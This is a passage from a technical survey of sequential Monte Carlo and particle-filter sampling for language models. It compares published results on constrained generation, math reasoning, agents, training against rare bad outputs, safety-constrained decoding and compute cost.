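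A user with an ordinary reward model cannot compute either quantity, because both require V*, but can compute the effective sample size in every run. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, which applies adaptive SMC to mathematics and coding, reports that a low minimum effective sample size relative to N strongly predicted failures, while the choice of resampling scheme made little difference. A low minimum is therefore a good reason to add particles or improve the proposal. A high minimum is less informative. For example, the effective sample size at the first token would be ten, the maximum, in the earlier case where a bad twist made all ten particles begin with A.

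## Does sampling closer to the posterior give better outputs?

A sampler can match the posterior closely and still produce poor texts if the posterior favors them. Suppose every finished text has a task score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer. The average score of the sampler's texts differs from the posterior's average by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If 60% of the posterior's texts are correct, a sampler at a distance of 0.1 is correct between 50% and 70% of the time. Moving closer narrows that range around 60%, which could raise or lower the sampler's accuracy.

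Most experiments measure only the task score. Work on constraints has come closest to measuring both.

### From masking to resampling on four tasks

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) added the parts of SMC to a token mask one at a time. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters generated molecules, SQL queries and goals for a block-stacking planner. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 generated Python for data analysis.

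The mask came from a grammar in every task except Python, where the model already wrote grammatical code. Each task also had a check too slow to run on every candidate token. For planning, this check simulated a correct plan and tested whether the result fitted the goal written so far. For Python, it ran the finished statements on a test case and looked for errors. For SQL, it checked that each column belonged to a table in the query, and for molecules it used a validator that accepts partial formulas.

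The table gives average scores out of 100 with ten particles, weighting each output by its particle's weight. The molecule score measures drug-likeness, and the other scores measure accuracy.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
| Mask | 8.6 | 18.9 | — | 55.9 |
| Mask, weights | 8.3 | 22.8 | — | 59.7 |
| Mask, weights, resampling | 40.1 | 20.5 | — | 59.6 |
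| Mask, slow check | 28.9 | 39.2 | — | 58.1 |
| Mask, slow check, weights | 25.7 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 61.8 |
| Mask, slow check, weights, resampling | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

Adding the slow check changes the target distribution, so we can learn little about sampling accuracy from the resulting improvement. In Python, the check runs the same test case later used to grade the program. Resampling does not change the target or add new information, but it raised accuracy on planning goals from 8.3% to 40.1%, the clearest sign in the table that better sampling can help. With the slow check included, resampling also improved results for molecules and Python but made no difference for SQL.

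The weights, which correct the distortion that masking introduces, had a smaller effect. They raised SQL accuracy by nearly four points with or without the slow check, but had no significant effect on planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort these formal languages less than it distorts ordinary prose.

To compare how closely the methods matched the posterior, they estimated ln Z − KL(q‖π*) from 100 runs of each method. Since ln Z is the same for every method on a given problem, a higher value means a closer match. But ln Z varies between problems, so they compared the methods on one representative problem per task. Leaving out the weights gave a significantly worse match in all four tasks. Resampling significantly improved the match for planning and Python, but not for molecules or SQL.

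Loula and colleagues conclude that outputs score higher because they approximate the posterior more closely. The effects of resampling on planning, Python and SQL fit this explanation. The molecule results fit it less well, because resampling raised the score by 17 points with no significant change in how closely the outputs matched the posterior. The weights also brought the planning outputs closer to the posterior without making them more accurate. The evidence supports a link, but it can't show how strong the link is because only one problem was tested per task.

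They also tested whether the target was good by comparing each distinct output's estimated probability with its score. With full SMC, the correlation was about 0.8 for planning, molecules and SQL, but only 0.37 for Python. More accurate sampling should therefore help less on the Python task, where many probable programs are wrong.

Resampling also saved computation. On three of the four tasks, SMC with a tenth as many particles did at least as well as importance sampling. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

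### Twisted SMC and particle filtering for mathematics

For math problems, the potential is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every sample from the posterior is then correct, so a sampler's mistakes all come from an inaccurate V̂ or too few particles. The correct answer isn't available at test time, so a learned score has to replace the true potential, even for finished solutions.

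*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. It builds on weighted voting, which samples many solutions, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest total score. Weighted voting is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal, so it wastes compute on solutions that went wrong early. The paper's method resamples partial solutions after reasoning steps, using a value network trained on the base model's own solutions.

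| Method, 240 solutions per problem | Llemma-7B, MATH500 | DeepSeek-7B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 41.2% | 52.8% |
| Weighted vote, best of three reward models | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Twisted SMC, majority vote | 44.2% | 55.6% |
| Twisted SMC, weighted vote | 46.4% | 60.8% |

The two majority votes differ only in how the solutions were generated, and the one using twisted SMC scored about three points higher. The rest of the gain came from weighting the votes. Both base models are very weak by today's standards. They solved 19.4% and 30.8% of the problems in a single attempt without sampling.

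*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and an existing process reward model, a network that scores partial solutions. After each step, its particle filter randomly copies or drops partial solutions, with probabilities based on their scores. The table compares the particle filter with best-of-64 and DVTS, a parallel form of beam search that always keeps the highest-scoring steps. All the sampling methods had a budget of 64 generations and used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model.

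| Base model | One greedy answer | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

On MATH500, the particle filter led best-of-64 by 13 and 16 points with the two Llama models, but by only about 3 and 4 points with the specialized Qwen models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, it led by one to three problems. Puri and colleagues also report that DVTS needed 4 to 16 times as many generations to reach the same accuracy.

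Their explanation is that searching for the highest score exploits mistakes in the reward model, while sampling relies on the scores only up to a point. The results are consistent with that, but the particle filter does not sample from the posterior for the final score. Twisted SMC divides each new value by the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel. The particle filter resamples in proportion to exp(score) at every step without dividing, so the score of every prefix counts. Suppose one ten-step solution scores 0.9 at every step, and another scores 0.5 for the first five steps and 0.9 for the rest. Apart from their base probabilities, twisted SMC would give them equal weight, while the particle filter favors the first by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. That preference may well be sensible in mathematics, but then the gains are evidence for sampling from a different distribution than the posterior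 for the final score.

Golowich and colleagues compared accuracy on individual problems, because an average can hide problems where SMC hurts accuracy. They ran 32-particle SMC and best-of-32 a hundred times each on every MATH500 problem, using a small Qwen2.5 model and the same reward model as Puri and colleagues. Both methods returned the text with the highest final score. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and results were similar on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

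### When a less accurate value gives more correct answers

Golowich and colleagues made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter on ten MATH500 problems and compared SMC's accuracy with the chi-squared divergence, their measure of the error in V̂. A larger divergence often coincided with higher accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect from their sampling theory. They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions, but also some of the ways to reach a correct solution.

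Suppose a solution starts with route A or route B, each with probability 0.5, and the base model then succeeds 80% of the time on A and 20% on B. The program resamples once, after the choice of route, and the base model finishes the solution with no further check.

| Score used for resampling | Share on A | Correct answers | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.36 |
| Square root of V* | 0.67 | 60% | 0.08 |
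| V* | 0.80 | 68% | 0 |
| V* squared | 0.94 | 76% | 0.36 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 80% | infinite |

The exact value puts 20% of the particles on B because 20% of correct solutions go through B. But most particles on B will fail, and nothing removes the failures afterward, so a user who wants one correct answer does better by abandoning B. Sampling correct solutions in their natural proportions requires keeping B and discarding the failures at the end.

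In this experiment, the researchers changed only the sharpness of one reward model and measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen final particle, so the result doesn't show whether better-trained reward models help. When Puri and colleagues compared four reward models on 100 problems, the choice of model clearly affected accuracy.

Feng and colleagues found an advantage in the other direction. They resampled with the square root of the estimated value, which is flatter, and it worked better than the value itself. Their reason is statistical. If the base model writes the next step without guidance, the previous target that minimizes the variance of the next weight is

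π_(t−1)(prefix) ∝ √(sum over next steps of π_t(extended prefix)² / π_ref(next step | prefix))

At the last step, π_t is proportional to the base probability times φ. Since φ is 0 or 1, φ² = φ, and the formula reduces to π_ref(prefix) × √V*(prefix). Applying the formula at each earlier step gives the same form. The square root keeps more particles on prefixes that rarely succeed, so the successes that do occur don't carry such large weights.

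The two results suit different uses of the output. Feng and colleagues weighted the finished solutions and combined 240 of them in a vote, which benefits from a stable estimate for every answer. When the output is a single random particle, no later step corrects the selection, so a sharper choice helps.

Resampling too early in a solution, when the scores contain little information, is another possible reason why following V̂ more closely can hurt. Feng and colleagues allow at most five rounds of resampling, and none in the first 50 tokens. They also found that a reward model trained on human labels of each step as right or wrong was a poor guide for resampling. A step can be correct even if the base model is unlikely to finish the solution from there.

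The target can also be flawed, either because a wrong answer gains the most probability, as happened with power sampling, or because the reward model overrates some wrong solutions.

### Agents

An agent's text includes its actions, and a website or simulator responds between them. Hwang and colleagues tested Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC) in three environments: online shopping (WebShop), school science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting items from recipes (TextCraft). AMC ran 15 attempts in parallel and resampled them once or twice, using a value network with 8 or 11 billion parameters.

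| Environment | Agent's model | One attempt | Best-of-15 | AMC, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SciWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TextCraft | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
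| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Both methods kept whichever of 15 attempts earned the most reward from the environment. The scores therefore measure whether at least one attempt went well, which is a different goal from drawing one sample from the posterior.

AMC did worse than best-of-15 in the last row. Hwang and colleagues think GPT-5.1 was already so good at TextCraft that its attempts gave the value network little variety to learn from, and AMC then dropped some attempts that would have succeeded. The TextCraft training set had only 44 tasks.

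They prove that resampling with the exact value function never lowers the average reward, but note that even then it can lower the chance of at least one success. Suppose one of two attempts is certain to earn 1 and the other 0. Best-of-2 always succeeds. At β = 1, resampling draws two copies, each of the good attempt with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73, so both are bad 7% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but the expected best reward falls from 1 to 0.93.

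Other choices that theory would favor didn't help either. With five attempts, resampling whenever the effective sample size fell below a threshold scored at most 0.44 on WebShop and 0.23 on SciWorld, compared with 0.45 and 0.26 for resampling at steps chosen in advance on validation tasks. On TextCraft, resampling at four steps did worse than resampling at one or two. A value network trained on an estimate of the soft value, which the posterior requires, scored 0.33 on SciWorld, compared with 0.35 for one trained on the ordinary future reward. That difference is about one standard error, and the soft value estimate was rough because it used only three attempts per state.

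### Searching for failures during training

Missing part of a distribution matters more when the aim is to find failures and remove them. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the model writes it. If a model fails once in a million responses, about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 responses will include a failure.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces a training method, RePULSe, that looks for these texts on purpose. Its target turns the usual posterior upside down:

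target probability of y ∝ π_θ(y) × exp(−r(y)/β)

Here π_θ is the model in training. The target favors low-reward texts that π_θ is still fairly likely to write, so it changes as π_θ learns. A second language model, q, generates candidate texts, importance weights correct for the difference between q and the target, and training lowers the probability π_θ gives to these texts. The usual reinforcement learning term keeps the average reward high. The second model is trained to minimize KL(target‖q), because if it found only one kind of failure, training would leave the others in place.

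In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2 continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The outputs were short enough to compute the total probability of continuations containing words from a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely reduced it further. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per training step, so every method received the same number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates.

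In larger reported experiments, RePULSe also gave a better tradeoff between average reward and bad outputs, and more resistance to adversarial prompts. These results support sampling from the low-reward region, but they don't establish how accurate that sampling has to be.

### Safety limits during decoding

A limit on harm can turn sampling accuracy into a safety requirement. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start from a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm. They maximize the usual KL-regularized objective on condition that the average cost stays within a budget τ. The solution is again a posterior, with the reward

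r_λ(y) = r(y) − λ × c(y)

λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. Raising it never increases the posterior's average harm, so a program can find the right value by binary search on a small set of prompts, sampling several responses to each.

Suppose the base model gives a safe reply or a risky one with equal probability. The safe reply has r = 1 and c = 0, and the risky one has r = 2 and c = 1. Let β = 1. Without a penalty on harm (λ = 0), the risky reply has a posterior probability of 73%. To lower this to the limit of τ = 0.2, the odds of the risky reply must be 1 to 4. These odds are e^(1 − λ), so λ = 1 + ln 4 ≈ 2.39.

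The calculation holds for the posterior over complete replies. If costs lie between 0 and 1, a sampler at a total variation distance of 0.1 from that posterior could have an average cost of 0.3, which exceeds the budget of 0.2. Chittepu and colleagues call the method a heuristic when a per-token decoder uses r_λ, because such decoders don't compute the look-ahead values that the posterior requires.

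Best-of-N does not sample exactly from the posterior, because it returns the highest-scoring draft and so depends on N instead of β. The paper nevertheless treats the posterior interpretation as exact for methods that sample whole texts, including best-of-N. Rejection sampling with r_λ would meet the budget on average if λ were exact. In the paper's experiments, best-of-N still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods, and came close to fine-tuned models.

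A limit on average cost still permits an occasional very harmful reply. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for responses that are safe with a probability approaching one. It treats generation as a constrained Markov decision process, which means choosing a sequence of actions to earn reward while keeping cost within a limit. When cost is known only for complete responses, a small network learns to predict it from the language model's internal state. Both approaches define safety by the cost function, so neither guarantee covers harm that the function fails to detect.

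### What the gains cost

Studies often compare methods at an equal number of generated texts, which leaves out the reward model's computation. The table counts the work for a 500-token answer, ignoring the prompt. Per-token guidance scores ten candidates for each token, and SMC scores its particles every 50 tokens. A reward model that stores its earlier computation processes only the new tokens at each call, but otherwise it must reprocess the whole prefix.

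| Method | Tokens generated | Reward-model calls | Tokens read, with storage | Tokens read, without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token guidance | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.25 million |
| Best-of-32 | 16,000 | 32 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| SMC, 32 particles | 16,000 | 320 | 16,000 | 88,000 |
| Fine-tuned model | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With storage, SMC and best-of-32 need about the same amount of computation. Without it, the reward model reads 5.5 times as many tokens for SMC. The difference matters most when the reward model is larger than the language model, as with the 7-billion-parameter reward model and the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison between the particle filter and DVTS is fairer in this respect, because both score partial solutions.

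The methods also differ in memory use and waiting time. Best-of-N can generate its drafts one after another or on separate machines. SMC must keep all its particles available and wait for the slowest one before each resampling, although copies can share the stored computation for their common prefix. Feng and colleagues note that the wait is longer when reasoning steps differ in length, and suggest resampling after a fixed number of tokens. Puri and colleagues list the delay from running a reward model as a limitation of their method. Per-token guidance stores only one text, but it can't add the next token until the reward model has scored the candidates. In Rashid and colleagues' dialogue tests, best-of-10 achieved much higher reward than per-token guidance but used several times the computation.

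For agents, the value network uses a small part of the compute because it runs only at the start and when AMC resamples. Hwang and colleagues estimate that 15 attempts with AMC generally match best-of-20, which saves about 25% of the compute. They also compared AMC with GRPO training on SciWorld, using Qwen2.5-3B as the agent in both cases.

| Method | Score | Training cost | Cost of running the test |
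|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one attempt | 0.182 | $395 | $5 |
| GRPO, best-of-20 | 0.187 | $395 | $50 |
| AMC, 5 attempts | 0.133 | $148 | $47 |
| AMC, 20 attempts | 0.216 | $148 | $211 |

AMC with 20 attempts scored highest, and its total cost for training and one test was lower than GRPO's. But each test costs $161 more than GRPO with best-of-20, so the second test uses up the $248 saved on training. Fine-tuning is therefore cheaper for an agent in regular use, if the weights are available. AMC can also use stronger models whose weights aren't available, such as GPT-5.1, which scored 0.518 on the same tasks with five attempts.

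None of the three mathematics studies compares SMC with per-token guidance by the same reward model, or with reinforcement learning on the same base model, at equal total computation. None measures both distance from the posterior and accuracy for all these methods on the same problems. Their language models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the strongest agent, GPT-5.1, ran without its built-in reasoning. Models at the end of 2026 are far more capable and would gain little from 32 attempts at many of these problems. It is unknown whether SMC would keep its advantage on problems hard enough to challenge them, where a reward model may also have more trouble telling good partial solutions from bad ones.
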